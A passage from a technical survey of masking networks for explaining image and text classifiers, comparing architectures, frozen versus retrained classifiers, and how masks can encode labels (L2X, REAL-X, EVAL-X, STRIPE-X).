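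Binarising the masks also changed little, because most of the soft masks that Phang and colleagues trained already had values close to 0 or 1. The average-value penalty probably contributes to this, because it rises at a constant rate as a pixel becomes more visible. If the classifier terms also improve at a constant rate, the best value is always 0 or 1, depending on which rate is higher. An intermediate value is best only when making the pixel partly visible provides most of the benefit, or when another term, such as squared total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels.

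With SEAMS, Trędowicz and colleagues also get nearly binary masks without a binarisation penalty, because the normalise-and-clip step makes pixels share a budget, so raising one pixel's mask value lowers the others'. Every pixel starts at 0.25. If the budget is 0.02 and the optimiser raises the underlying numbers $\ell_i$ to 5 for 2% of the pixels and lowers them to −5 for the rest, the selected pixels get a mask value of 0.94 and the others about 0.001. Raising $\ell_i$ further for the selected pixels soon brings their mask values to the upper limit of 1, where they are clipped.

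### What a binary mask gains and loses

A binary mask has no half-visible pixels, so viewers know exactly what the classifier received. A soft mask can hide much less than it appears to. For example, over a black fill, a pixel with a mask value of 0.25 is darker but keeps its hue, so the classifier may still use it.

The DNA experiment shows how large this effect can be. *What You Read is What You Classify* measures accuracy averaged equally over the groups of organisms, from broad superkingdoms such as bacteria down to individual genera:

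| Input to the classifier | Superkingdom | Phylum | Genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 99.05% | 97.39% | 71.67% |
| Soft mask | 98.39% | 95.51% | 69.88% |
| Mask rounded to 0 or 1 | 76.42% | 52.60% | 40.86% |
| Visible segments, one at a time | 69.98% | 49.92% | 36.32% |

The soft masks preserve almost all the accuracy, but rounding them removes much of it. About 67% of the mask values were above 0.5 and the average was 0.73, so the values below 0.5 must have averaged at least 0.17. The classifier was evidently still using those partly hidden tokens. The blank gaps in a rounded sequence might also reduce the classifier's accuracy, but classifying each visible segment separately did not restore it. That test is not decisive, because it also removes the context between segments.

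Partial hiding has no clear meaning for text or DNA, because a token is a category with no intermediate values. *What You Read is What You Classify* multiplies each token's embedding, the vector that represents it inside the classifier, by its mask value. This shortens the vector but keeps its direction, which the paper describes as keeping the meaning of a word like "apple" while reducing its influence. The influence may not fall much, though, because many transformers rescale each token's vector to a standard size before processing it, which can undo the shortening. The researchers had to apply the mask again just before this classifier averages its token vectors, because otherwise a fully masked sequence did not give a roughly uniform output.

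The main drawback of a binary mask is that it does not rank the visible pixels by importance. Tests that restore pixels one by one need such a ranking. When Gupta and colleagues ranked pixels from masks with many values of exactly 1, the default rule for breaking ties left odd horizontal lines in the images.

Soft values are not always a good measure of importance, though. Under squared total variation, a value of 0.5 may mean only that the pixel lies halfway across a blurred edge.

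## Designing the masking network

The design of the masking network limits which masks it can produce, regardless of which masks would score well under the loss. If the network outputs one value for each 32 by 32 block of pixels, its masks are too coarse to trace a dog's ear, however weak the smoothness penalty. Giving the network the edges in the photograph lets it trace the ear closely, but it can do this even if the classifier never used the ear.

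### Dabkowski and Gal's network

Dabkowski and Gal built their masking network as a *U-Net*, a design that shrinks an image to a coarse grid of features and then enlarges the grid in steps. The shrinking half, or *encoder*, is a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with its weights kept fixed. Its last stage turns a 224 by 224 pixel photograph into a 7 by 7 grid, in which each cell represents a block of 32 by 32 pixels.

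A class filter then decides roughly where the mask goes:

$$Y_{ij} = X_{ij}\,\sigma\big(X_{ij}^{\top} C_s\big)$$

Here $X_{ij}$ is the list of features in one cell, $C_s$ is a vector that the network learns for class $s$, and $\sigma$ turns their product into a number between 0 and 1. The features pass through at 98% of their strength if the product is 4, and at 2% if it is −4. For the class "desk", the filter can suppress the cells that contain a cat. It works on the 7 by 7 grid, so it affects the mask's position but adds no sharpness.

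Three upsampling blocks enlarge the grid to 14 by 14, 28 by 28 and then 56 by 56. Each block combines the enlarged grid with the encoder's features of the same size, which arrive through a *skip connection*, a direct link that bypasses the coarser stages. Most of the sharpness comes from these links, because the 7 by 7 grid is too coarse to show where the cat's ear ends, while the encoder's 56 by 56 features locate edges to within about four pixels.

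The last layer outputs two numbers for each position, $C_0$ and $C_1$, and the mask value is

$$M = \frac{|C_0|}{|C_0|+|C_1|}$$

Values of 9 and 1 give a mask value of 0.9. This formula can reach exactly 0 or 1, whereas the usual sigmoid only approaches them. Dabkowski and Gal chose it, however, because networks with sigmoid or tanh outputs did not train properly.

The network then enlarges the 56 by 56 mask fourfold by linear interpolation. A jump from 0 to 1 between neighbouring values becomes a ramp of four pixels, typically with values of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The ramp hardly matters for the outline of a dog, but it would blur a blood vessel three pixels wide.

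Dabkowski and Gal used the same ResNet-50 encoder to explain the classifiers AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The fine edges in the masks for AlexNet therefore come from ResNet-50's features.

### Smaller, larger and attached networks

Phang and colleagues use a much simpler masking network with only two layers of convolutions. It takes as input the activations of five layers of the classifier it explains. One convolution processes each layer's activations, the network copies values to bring them to the same size, and a second convolution combines them into a mask. The network has no class filter and does not refine the mask in stages.

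Stalder and colleagues chose a far larger network, DeepLabV3, commonly used for *semantic segmentation*, which means labelling every pixel with the kind of object it belongs to. It receives only the photograph and outputs a 224 by 224 mask for every class. They trained it from scratch because a pretrained DeepLabV3 has already learned from human-drawn outlines, so it could mask objects well without learning anything from the classifier.

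Ra-NEM, the ranking method of Møller and colleagues, belongs to a family called Neural Explanation Masks. These methods use the frozen classifier as the encoder of a U-Net and train only the enlarging half, or *decoder*, without labels. Skip connections carry the classifier's activations to the decoder at several resolutions.

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) present AHA in *Learn to Rank*. AHA also ranks every pixel. Its encoder is DINOv3, a large general-purpose vision transformer with fixed weights, and its forward pass does not use the classifier's activations.

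| Network | What it reads | What training adjusts | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dabkowski and Gal | Features from a fixed ResNet-50, and a class | Decoder and class vectors | 56 by 56 mask, enlarged fourfold |
| Phang and colleagues | The classifier's activations | Two layers of convolutions | One mask for the image |
| Stalder and colleagues | The photograph | The whole network | One mask per class |
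| Ra-NEM | The classifier's activations | Decoder | One score per pixel |
| AHA | Features from DINOv3, and a class | Decoder and class vectors | One score per pixel |

### Which classifier layers help

Phang and colleagues trained new masking networks that could read only some of the classifier's five layers. Layer 1 is closest to the image and has a 56 by 56 grid, while layer 5 has a 7 by 7 grid. The errors below are localisation errors in percent.

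| Layers | Error, frozen | Average mask, frozen | Error, retrained | Average mask, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.2 | 84.0% | 71.9 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 46.4 | 61.5% | 65.1 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 43.9 | 51.6% | 45.1 | 54.9% |
| 4 | 36.9 | 41.2% | 35.1 | 48.2% |
| 5 | 37.9 | 40.9% | 35.2 | 48.5% |
| 4 and 5 | 36.1 | 37.8% | 33.2 | 46.4% |
| 3 to 5 | 35.7 | 36.2% | 33.4 | 47.1% |
| All | 35.7 | 35.5% | 33.4 | 47.1% |

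Using only layers 4 and 5 works about as well as using all five. The error is 0.4 points higher with a frozen classifier and 0.2 points lower with retrained ones, differences small enough that they could be noise. Layer 1 alone fails with both kinds of classifier. With a frozen classifier, its masks keep 84% of the image, and their error is barely below the 50.9% obtained by drawing a box around the whole photograph. With retrained classifiers, its masks are almost empty.

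Some of this failure may come from the penalty weights, which Phang and colleagues had tuned for the network with all five layers and which may suit layer 1 badly. The network is also very shallow, and its two layers of convolutions cannot combine the small patches of edge and texture that layer 1 describes into a whole object such as a dog. A deeper decoder might make better use of them.

Localisation error is a poor test of fine detail, because a box around a mask hardly changes when the mask's outline becomes more precise. Phang and colleagues also compared the masks pixel by pixel with human-drawn outlines, using a precision score (higher is better). Including early layers did not improve this score either. With a frozen classifier, it was 58.1 for layers 4 and 5 and 57.3 for all layers. With retrained classifiers, it was 61.2 and 60.2 respectively.

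Layers 4 and 5 therefore seem to contain most of what this network needs to find the object. Each cell of layer 4 covers 16 by 16 pixels, so any finer detail in the mask must come from earlier layers or from interpolation. The classifier may well use fine detail, such as the texture of fur, but layer 4 does not record exactly which pixels the texture came from. A sharp edge taken from layer 1 shows where the photograph changes, but that change may not affect the classifier's output.

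### Where the outline comes from

The main worry about masking networks is that they can learn to outline objects. A sharp boundary would then reflect what the masking network has learned about objects rather than how the classifier uses them.

Training can reward a masking network for outlining whole objects, even though the loss has no term for objects. Suppose a classifier recognises foxes by the head in half of all photographs and by the tail in the other half, and the masking network cannot predict which part it will use. Hiding the part that the classifier needs raises the loss by 2, and showing the part that it doesn't need raises the loss by 0.1. Guessing one part therefore raises the loss by about 1 on average, while showing both raises it by only 0.1. The network should show the whole fox and stop at its edge, because the background rarely matters. This policy gives the lowest average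 loss across the dataset, but every mask is wrong because it includes a part that the classifier didn't need.

Dabkowski and Gal accept that their network might have biases of its own, but argue that these do not seem to hurt its scores. They also trained a smaller masking network on CIFAR-10, with a randomly initialised encoder in place of the pretrained ResNet-50. People could still easily recognise the objects in the masked images, so Dabkowski and Gal conclude that the method does not depend on a pretrained network that might introduce biases. This result rules out pretraining as the only source of the outlines. But the network could still have learned to outline objects while learning to mask, which would also make the objects recognisable.

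Their comparison of three classifiers is stronger evidence. The masks for AlexNet covered slightly larger regions than those for the other two, and had a localisation error of 39.8%, against 36.9% for GoogLeNet and 36.7% for ResNet-50. The encoder and the training method were the same, so the difference probably comes from the classifier. Dabkowski and Gal suggest that AlexNet is weaker and needs more evidence. However, the masks for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 were very similar, which could mean that the two classifiers use the same evidence or that the masking network mostly outlines objects.

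Stalder and colleagues' masks do not always follow objects. Their "train" masks include the tracks, and their masks for some animals often concentrate on the head. A network that had only learned to segment would do neither. Their masks are also specific to a class. On photographs with cats, the classifier's average probability for "cat" was 61% when they applied the "cat" mask and 6% when they applied the "dog" mask. When they trained the same architecture with Dabkowski and Gal's loss, the figures were 73% and 59%, so the loss contributes more to this specificity than the architecture does. A good segmentation network would also pass this test, because it too masks cats and dogs separately.

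Stalder and colleagues also note that the classifier's accuracy can drop slightly on masked images, and suggest that this may be because the masks remove background the classifier had relied on. If so, the masks leave out some of the evidence and make the classifier appear to rely less on background than it does.

Møller and colleagues reply that Ra-NEM receives only the classifier's activations and never the image, so it is unlikely to have learned a shortcut such as segmenting the object. They add that its rankings change almost completely when random weights replace the classifier's weights. But a classifier's early activations contain the image's edges, and skip connections pass them to the decoder. Random weights would scramble those activations, so even a decoder that had learned only to outline objects would probably produce a different map.

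AHA makes the gap between training and output easy to measure. During training, it averages its pixel scores over the cells of a grid and ranks the cells. Exact ranking has no useful gradient, so AHA uses a soft version:

1. Compare the score $a_j$ of each cell with an evenly spaced target value $p_i$ for each rank, using $-(a_j-p_i)^2$ as a measure of how well they match.
2. Add Gumbel noise and take exponentials. Then rescale the rows and columns of the resulting table in turn until each adds up to 1. The entry $P_{ij}$ is now the share of rank $i$ that goes to cell $j$.
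3. Add up the first $k$ rows to get a soft mask of the top $k$ cells, $m_j^{(k)}=\sum_{i\le k}P_{ij}$. A cell with 0.8 of rank 1 and 0.15 of rank 2 has a value of 0.95 in the mask for $k=2$.
4. Run the classifier on images made with 16 such masks. The loss is the area under the deletion curve minus the area under the insertion curve.

The grid has between 7 and 28 cells on each side, so the smallest cells are 8 by 8 pixels. The classifier never receives a mask with finer detail than that, yet AHA outputs a score for every pixel. Schinagl and colleagues present the scores' close fit to object boundaries as an advantage. They shift the grid at random during training, which provides some indirect information about smaller details. The rest of the fine detail must come from DINOv3's features and the decoder.

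Schinagl and colleagues also tested whether AHA works for a classifier it was not trained on. They trained one version for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer that divides the image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and used it to explain ViT-B/16, which has smaller patches. The gap between the areas under the insertion and deletion curves, where larger is better, was 0.650, which is 9% lower than the 0.715 for a version trained for ViT-B/16. Maps from MDA, a method that optimises the same two curves separately for each image, lost 24% of their score in the same test. Schinagl and colleagues reason that classifiers tend to use similar evidence when they are right, and the test included only correctly classified images. But the result also means that much of AHA's map is not specific to one classifier.

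On this evidence, a mask's rough position probably depends on the classifier. Its exact outline is less reliable, especially where its detail is finer than any tested during training. Planting a known shortcut in the classifier would be a more direct test.

### An outline with thirteen parameters

One way to keep the edges of the photograph out of the mask is to restrict its shape. Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Extremal Contours*, do this with per-image optimisation. They describe the mask by a centre and by the distance $r$ from the centre to the outline in each direction $\theta$:

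$$r(\theta)=r_0+\mathrm{Re}\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k e^{ik\theta}$$

The number $r_0$ is the radius of a circle, and each further term adds $k$ waves around its edge. The method also keeps $r$ positive. It uses $K=5$, which gives the outline 13 adjustable numbers, compared with 50,176 for a mask with a separate value for each pixel. This makes it very hard for the optimiser to find a speckled adversarial mask.

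For a pixel at distance $\rho$ from the centre, the mask value is

$$m=\frac{1}{1+e^{\tau(\rho-r(\theta))}}$$

(The paper prints the exponent with the opposite sign, which would keep the area outside the outline.) The setting $\tau$ controls sharpness and rises from 1 to as much as 100 during optimisation. At 100, the mask falls from 0.9 to 0.1 over about five pixels of a 224-pixel image. This sharpness comes from a schedule that the researchers chose, so it isn't evidence about the classifier.

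Restricting the mask's shape also causes errors. A straight line from the centre to any point in the mask must stay inside the mask, which rules out holes and deep notches. The method also tends to produce rounded shapes, so it captures long, thin objects poorly and may include pixels that the classifier ignores. Karimzadeh and colleagues can combine two or four outlines in one mask, but long objects remain difficult to capture.

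No clear evidence shows that these masks are more faithful. On 100 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50, they scored 0.050 for faithfulness (95% confidence interval −0.022 to 0.122), while the fixed-area masks of Fong and colleagues scored 0.091. For a second classifier, the paper reports its own method's score as 0.045 in the main text but −0.033 in the appendix.

### One shared network or one optimisation per image

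A shared network is much faster once trained. In tests by Møller and colleagues, Ra-NEM took 0.004 seconds per image and the fixed-area method took 4.7 seconds. Karimzadeh and colleagues needed about 8.6 seconds per image, on a slower graphics card. Training Ra-NEM for a ResNet-50 takes about 700 seconds, so Ra-NEM saves time over the fixed-area method after roughly 150 images.

Dabkowski and Gal also objected that per-image optimisation overfits to the quirks of one photograph. Their network's localisation error for GoogLeNet was 36.9%, compared with 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's per-image masks. However, a network that outlines objects would also do well on that measure.

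A shared masking network's resistance to quirks is a disadvantage when the classifier actually relies on one. If a classifier labels one photograph "wolf" because of a watermark that appears nowhere else, per-image optimisation can find the watermark, but a shared network has not been trained on it and will probably mark the animal.

A shared network does not need much data. Phang and colleagues trained theirs with ten photographs for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and got a localisation error of 38.5%, only 0.7 points worse than training on all the photographs for the same number of steps and 2.7 points worse than the fully trained network. The variety of classes mattered more than the number of photographs, since ten photographs from each of 1,000 classes worked better than 125 from each of 100. These figures are for retrained classifiers, but a frozen one gave similar results.

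They conclude that a network with access to the classifier's activations can easily learn masks, and that researchers should reconsider both the methods and the metrics. If two layers of convolutions can score this well after so little training, a good localisation score may mainly show that the late layers already contain the object's position.

The shared network's other weakness is that it predicts a mask without checking it. Møller and colleagues say that Ra-NEM sometimes focuses on the wrong area, and they think the lack of checking is the main reason it did not win every comparison. Ra-NEM had the best faithfulness score for three of four classifiers but came fifth for VGG16, an older convolutional network. There it scored 0.139 lower than RISE, which tests thousands of random masks on each image.

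### Finding and repairing bad predictions

*Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) keeps the fast network for most inputs and uses more computation on those it probably explains badly. The paper works with text and tables, and with *Shapley values*, which score each feature by its average effect on the prediction when added to different sets of other features. In one example, a classifier had labelled a pizza review negative, and the fast network missed the words "not amazing" and wrongly highlighted "Better than".

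Their method needs an estimate of how bad each explanation is likely to be. One version trains 20 networks from different random starting points and measures how much their explanations disagree. The other trains a separate network to predict the error. If the estimate is below a threshold, the user gets the fast explanation $A$. Otherwise, the method computes a slower explanation $B$ by random sampling and returns a mixture:

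$$\lambda A+(1-\lambda)B$$

The method groups inputs by estimated error and sets $\lambda$ for each group. Mixing is useful because $B$ can be noisy. On two of the four datasets, replacing bad explanations with $B$ alone increased the average error, while the mixture reduced it.

The error estimates worked well. On a dataset of toxic and harmless text, the mean squared error was 0.032 over all inputs but only 0.007 for the half that the method rated most reliable. On restaurant reviews, the figures were 0.11 and 0.07.

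Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test images, and the mixture would not transfer well to masks. If $A$ keeps a dog's head and $B$ keeps its tail, an equal mixture shows both at half strength, which may not be enough for the classifier to recognise either. Measuring disagreement between the networks would transfer more easily, but it cannot detect a bias they all share, such as a learned tendency to outline the dog.

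Schinagl and colleagues repair the network's output by continuing to train it on the image the user wants explained. AHA takes a few gradient steps with the same loss as before, adjusting only the decoder and class vectors. For ViT-B/16, three steps raised the area under the insertion curve from 0.611 to 0.649 and lowered the area under the deletion curve from 0.138 to 0.121. Most of the gain came in these first steps. Some improvement is expected because the steps optimise approximations of the same two scores on the test image itself.

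A planted shortcut gives better evidence that refinement helps. Schinagl and colleagues added a small white circle to every training photograph of sunglasses and retrained ViT-B/16 for one pass through ImageNet. The new classifier recognised every photograph of sunglasses that contained the circle. They explained it with a version of AHA trained for the original classifier. AHA marked general features of the class at first, but its map shifted towards the circle over five refinement steps. The paper shows this in example images and doesn't report how often it worked, but the examples illustrate the danger of using an old masking network on a changed classifier.

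Refinement gives up much of the speed advantage. Three steps increase the time per image from 0.016 to 0.547 seconds. Training AHA for ViT-B/16 takes about 4.5 hours, and Schinagl and colleagues calculate how many images a user must explain before AHA becomes faster overall than three methods that need no training:

| Compared with | Time per image | Break-even, no refinement | Break-even, three steps |
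|---|---|---|---|
| MDA | 13.6 s | 1,190 | 1,240 |
| TIS | 1.17 s | 14,070 | 26,130 |
| ViT-CX | 0.86 s | 19,190 | 51,760 |

Training with 8 masks per image instead of 16 takes about two hours and cuts these break-even points by more than half, with a small loss of quality. The break-even points are based on elapsed time, but training used four graphics cards, while the times per image are for one. Counting the hours of every card would raise each break-even point about fourfold, to almost 5,000 images for MDA without refinement.

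## Freezing the classifier or training it on masked images

A frozen classifier was trained only on whole photographs, so its output on a photograph with a hole in it may reflect the hole as much as the remaining pixels. Training the classifier on masked images removes this problem, but it also changes the weights, so the mask explains the new classifier instead of the original one.

The classifier from earlier outputs "wolf" whenever there is snow. If it is frozen, it stops outputting "wolf" when a mask hides the snow, which correctly shows that it relied on the snow. If it instead keeps training on the masked photographs with their true labels, it will learn to recognise wolves by the animal, and the mask will have to grow until it covers the animal too. The final mask will then describe the evidence in the photograph well but misrepresent what the original classifier relied on.

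### Training against a pool of classifiers

Żołna and colleagues want that larger mask. They look for every pixel that any classifier could use, so in their imagined dataset of duplicated images the mask should cover both copies. Their objective averages over all possible classifiers $f$ and gives more weight to those that classify the masked-out images well:

$$\max_m\ \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[S(m,f)\big],\qquad p(f)\propto \exp\big(-L(m,f)\big)$$

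$L$ is the classifier's loss on the masked-out images, and $S$ rewards masks that are small and leave the classifier uncertain. Nobody can compute this average exactly, so they approximate it with a pool of saved classifiers. Each training round works as follows:

1. Take one small gradient step on the classifier, using both the original photographs and their masked-out versions.
2. At regular intervals, save a copy of the classifier in the pool. When the pool reaches 30 copies, delete one at random.
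3. Draw a classifier from the pool. Half the time this is the latest one, and otherwise it is a random earlier one.
4. Update the masking network to increase the entropy of that classifier's output on the masked-out image.

If the mask covers only the left copy of a duplicated image, step 1 teaches the classifier to use the right copy. The entropy then falls until the mask covers both copies. The original photographs in step 1 keep the classifier from getting worse at classifying ordinary images.

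The pool matters much less than the retraining:

| Classifiers kept | Localisation error |
|---|---|
| First only (frozen) | 53.5 |
| First and latest | 41.3 |
| Latest only | 36.5 |
| One in every 1,000 rounds | 36.2 |
| One in every 100 rounds | 36.1 |

Keeping only the latest classifier gives almost all of the gain. The pool reduces error by a further 0.4 points. This difference may be real, since ten training runs of the best version gave errors between 36.0 and 36.3, but it is a small improvement for a method that requires storing 30 networks.

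The frozen version did badly because its masks were adversarial. Most classifiers failed on its masked-out images, but their accuracy rose sharply once a simple algorithm filled the holes using nearby pixels, so the masks had disrupted the classifiers without removing the object. Filling the holes did not help in the same way with masks from the retrained version. Those masks were also smoother and closer to binary, with an average total variation of 2,500 compared with 7,000 for the frozen version, although neither version had a smoothness penalty. Masks may need less smoothing when the classifier keeps training because a speckled pattern that fools the classifier stops working once the classifier has trained on it.

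An experiment by Żołna and colleagues counts against reading these masks as explanations. They removed 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from the training of both networks, and the localisation error on those classes was 36.7%, compared with 35.6% when training included them. The masking network is therefore useful for finding objects, even ones its classifier never learned to name. But its masks of those objects cannot show the evidence for a class that the classifier is unable to predict.

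### Retrained and frozen classifiers compared

Phang and colleagues adopted the pool of 30 classifiers. They left the classifier's weights unchanged when updating the masking network, so the classifier never trained to reduce the mask's loss. With their best settings, they trained one masking network against a frozen ResNet-50 and another against the pool, which was trained continually. On the ImageNet validation set, the localisation error was 39.7% with the frozen classifier and 35.8% with the pool.

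This 3.9-point gap is far smaller than the 17.4 points Żołna and colleagues found. Phang and colleagues' frozen version had a total variation penalty and a preservation term, which the earlier frozen version lacked. So much of the original advantage of retraining probably came from suppressing adversarial masks, which penalties can do without changing the classifier.

Localisation error does not measure faithfulness, so the remaining gap is little evidence that the masks are more faithful. The average mask also grew from 37.1% to 44.6% of the image, as one would expect if it now included evidence that the original classifier ignored. On the crop-based score, where lower is better, continual training did better on the validation photographs (0.52 against 0.59) but worse on the images used to choose the settings (0.11 against 0.04).

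Phang and colleagues say that the two approaches address different notions of saliency. Freezing the classifier is meant to find the regions that matter to that classifier, while training it on masked images is meant to find regions that could matter to any classifier. They warn that the second approach "may be inadequate for interpreting a specific classifier".

### How a mask can carry the label

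Żołna and colleagues train the classifier and the masking network against each other. If the hole in a masked-out image had the outline of a giraffe, the classifier could learn to predict "giraffe" from the outline, but this would increase the masking network's loss. In other methods, which train the two networks to cooperate, an informative outline lowers the loss of both.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examines two such methods from 2018, L2X and INVASE. Each trains a masking network together with a *predictor*, a new classifier that receives only the masked input. In the paper's test on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits, L2X kept only one pixel per image, and the predictor still identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time.

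A single pixel of a handwritten digit doesn't contain nearly enough information to identify the digit. The masking network, which receives the whole image, had classified the digit and kept a pixel whose position indicated the class, and the predictor had learned which digit each position stood for. In this failure, called *encoding*, the mask conveys the label even when the pixels it keeps contain little evidence for it.

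Jethani and colleagues prove that joint training favours this outcome. Their first lemma applies when the input fully determines the label, there are no more classes than pixels, and the loss penalises every additional pixel kept. Under these conditions, the best possible pair of networks keeps at most one pixel per image.

When the masking network and the predictor are trained together, the position of the visible pixels can encode the class. Suppose the images are of the ten digits, and the pixels in the top row are numbered from 0 to 27. The masking network can keep only pixel 7 for an image of a 7, only pixel 3 for an image of a 3, and so on. Hidden pixels contain a special value that no real pixel has, so the predictor can distinguish them from visible ones. It learns that "pixel 7 visible" means "seven", whatever the colour of that pixel, and it makes no mistakes. A mask that showed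 the strokes of the digit could not be more accurate, and it would incur a penalty for dozens of pixels instead of one. Giving one digit an empty mask reduces the penalty slightly further. In a version of joint training that Jethani and colleagues built as a baseline, some 1s and 7s did get masks with few or no pixels.

With 784 pixels, a mask that keeps at most one pixel can take 785 forms, and a mask that keeps at most two can take 307,721, which is more than enough for a code. A second result extends the argument to uncertain labels, since each form can stand for a different list of class probabilities. The size penalty makes the problem worse because encoding gives the lowest penalty.

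A frozen classifier cannot learn such a code because its weights do not change. It is still vulnerable to adversarial masks, but those exploit responses it already had.

### Features that decide which other features matter

Joint training can also produce masks that look sensible but leave out something essential. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting deaths among patients with chest pain. A blood test for troponin measures heart injury. If the result is abnormal, images of the heart are the best guide to the patient's risk, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A masking network can use the troponin result to choose between showing the heart images and the X-ray, then hide the result itself. The predictor remains just as accurate, because it can infer the test result from which images are visible.

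They call troponin a *control flow feature* and prove that the best jointly trained pair omits such features whenever each additional feature carries a penalty. In three artificial datasets with 11 features, the sign of the eleventh determined which of the other features set the label. The eleventh feature is therefore relevant to every example, but L2X selected it in only 24 to 62% of examples and INVASE in 38 to 47%.

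### Training the predictor on random subsets

The remedy of Jethani and colleagues is to keep the predictor from learning what the masks mean. In their method, REAL-X, the predictor $q_\theta$ trains on random masks $r$, which keep each feature with a probability of one half regardless of the input:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log q_\theta(y\mid \Phi(x,r))\big]$$

The masking network then trains against this predictor, with a penalty $\lambda$ for each feature that its mask $s$ keeps:

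$$\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log q_\theta(y\mid \Phi(x,s)) - \lambda\lVert s\rVert_0\big],\qquad s\sim q_\beta(s\mid x)$$

Here $\beta$ stands for the masking network's weights and $\lVert s\rVert_0$ is the number of kept features. The fact that pixel 7 is visible gives this predictor no information about the digit, because pixel 7 was visible in half of the training images of each digit.

EVAL-X uses the same kind of predictor to check another method's masks. The predictor trains separately, on randomly masked inputs, and then classifies the inputs that the other method masked. It should classify them poorly if the masks only encode the label and don't keep the evidence for it.

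| Method on MNIST | Accuracy, own predictor | Accuracy, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| Joint-training baseline | 92.8% | 56.9% |

L2X's accuracy falls to roughly that of guessing among ten digits. The joint-training baseline and REAL-X use the same optimiser and size penalty, so the 30-point difference between them under EVAL-X comes from how each trains its predictor. REAL-X also selected the control flow feature every time in the three artificial datasets.

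Jethani and colleagues repeated the comparison on 5,600 chest X-rays, half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% under EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked the masks for 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough to make the diagnosis, and REAL-X came first almost every time, with an average rank of 1.08. This ranking measures plausibility and is only indirect evidence of faithfulness.

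Training with random masks hardly ever exposes the predictor to small ones, so its output on them is an extrapolation. On a digit, a random mask keeps about 392 of the 784 pixels, and almost never fewer than 350, while a mask that keeps 5% of the image has only 39. Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with 2,048 separate predictors, one for every possible subset of 11 features, and found only small differences, but that check is impossible for the 2^784 subsets of a digit's pixels.

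In the table, REAL-X also loses seven points under EVAL-X, even though its predictor and EVAL-X were both trained on random masks. The masking network may have learned masks that exploit errors in its own predictor, much as adversarial masks exploit errors in a frozen classifier.

REAL-X trained with true labels explains the data, not any existing classifier. To explain a classifier, one can train the predictor on that classifier's outputs. The predictor then learns to infer those outputs from masked images, but it may do so from pixels the classifier doesn't rely on. In the wolf dataset, where wolves always appear with snow, a predictor given only the animal would learn that the original classifier nearly always outputs "wolf" for such photographs. A mask that keeps only the animal would therefore count as sufficient, although the original classifier responds to the snow.

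### A formal definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn the idea into a statistical test. Let $v$ be the set of features that the mask keeps, $a$ their values, and $E_v = 1$ the event that the method chose this particular set. The explanation encodes if, for some share of inputs,

$$q(y\mid x_v=a,\ E_v=1)\ \neq\ q(y\mid x_v=a)$$

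In words, knowing that the method chose these features says more about the label than their values do.

Their smallest example has three random bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The label equals $a$ with probability 0.9 if $c$ is 1, and equals $b$ with probability 0.9 if $c$ is 0. A method that shows only $a$ when $c$ is 1 and only $b$ when $c$ is 0 is encoding, because its choice of bit reveals the hidden value of $c$. Suppose it shows $a=1$. The label is then 1 with probability 0.9, because $c$ must be 1. If we knew only that $a=1$, the probability would be 0.7, because $c$ would be equally likely to be 0, in which case $a$ doesn't help predict the label.

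EVAL-X estimates the average log-probability of the label given the visible values alone. For this example one can work the scores out by hand (higher is better):

| Bits shown | Score | Encodes? |
|---|---|---|
| $c$, then $a$ or $b$ as $c$ dictates | −0.33 | No |
| $a$ or $b$, with $c$ hidden | −0.44 | Yes |
| Always $a$ | −0.61 | No |
| Always $c$ | −0.69 | No |

An explanation without encoding gets the best score here, and Puli and colleagues prove that this holds in general for EVAL-X. But if the mask can show only one bit, the encoding method scores higher. A high EVAL-X score therefore rules out encoding only when the mask was allowed to show everything relevant. Scoring a mask by removing its pixels and retraining a classifier doesn't provide even this guarantee.

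REAL-X also fails under a tight size limit. Puli and colleagues built images from four patches, in which the colour on the left decided whether the upper or the lower animal picture set the label. When limited to one patch, REAL-X showed the relevant animal and hid the colour in every image. Training on random masks stops the predictor from learning to infer the label from the mask itself, but the masking network can still base its selection on pixels it hides. A saliency mask with a very small budget can therefore leave out the reason for the selection even when every visible pixel is relevant.

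Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts from the EVAL-X score a penalty for the information that the choice of mask adds about the label. On the four-patch images, EVAL-X gave the encoding method −0.41 and an uninformative method that does not encode −0.61. STRIPE-X reversed the order, giving them −0.87 and −0.61. The penalty depends on how likely each mask is given the visible content. This probability is easy to estimate with four possible masks but would be very hard to estimate with pixel masks, because almost every photograph has a different mask.

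*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) gives a stricter condition. A method leaks nothing if and only if the probability of choosing a set of features depends only on the values of the features in that set. This means that changing a hidden pixel must never change the mask. Ordinary masking networks fail this condition because they process the whole image before choosing a mask. Oosterhuis et al. also argue that REAL-X lessens the leakage problem without solving it.

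Their solution reveals features in steps, basing each step only on what earlier steps have revealed. With the three bits, it would reveal $c$ first and then $a$ or $b$. The first step has to follow the same rule for every input, and no step can hide a feature again. On a photograph, such a method might reveal the centre, find only water, and have to keep that patch in the mask while it searched for the seal, so guaranteeing against leakage would make the mask larger.

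### Random values in place of a fixed fill

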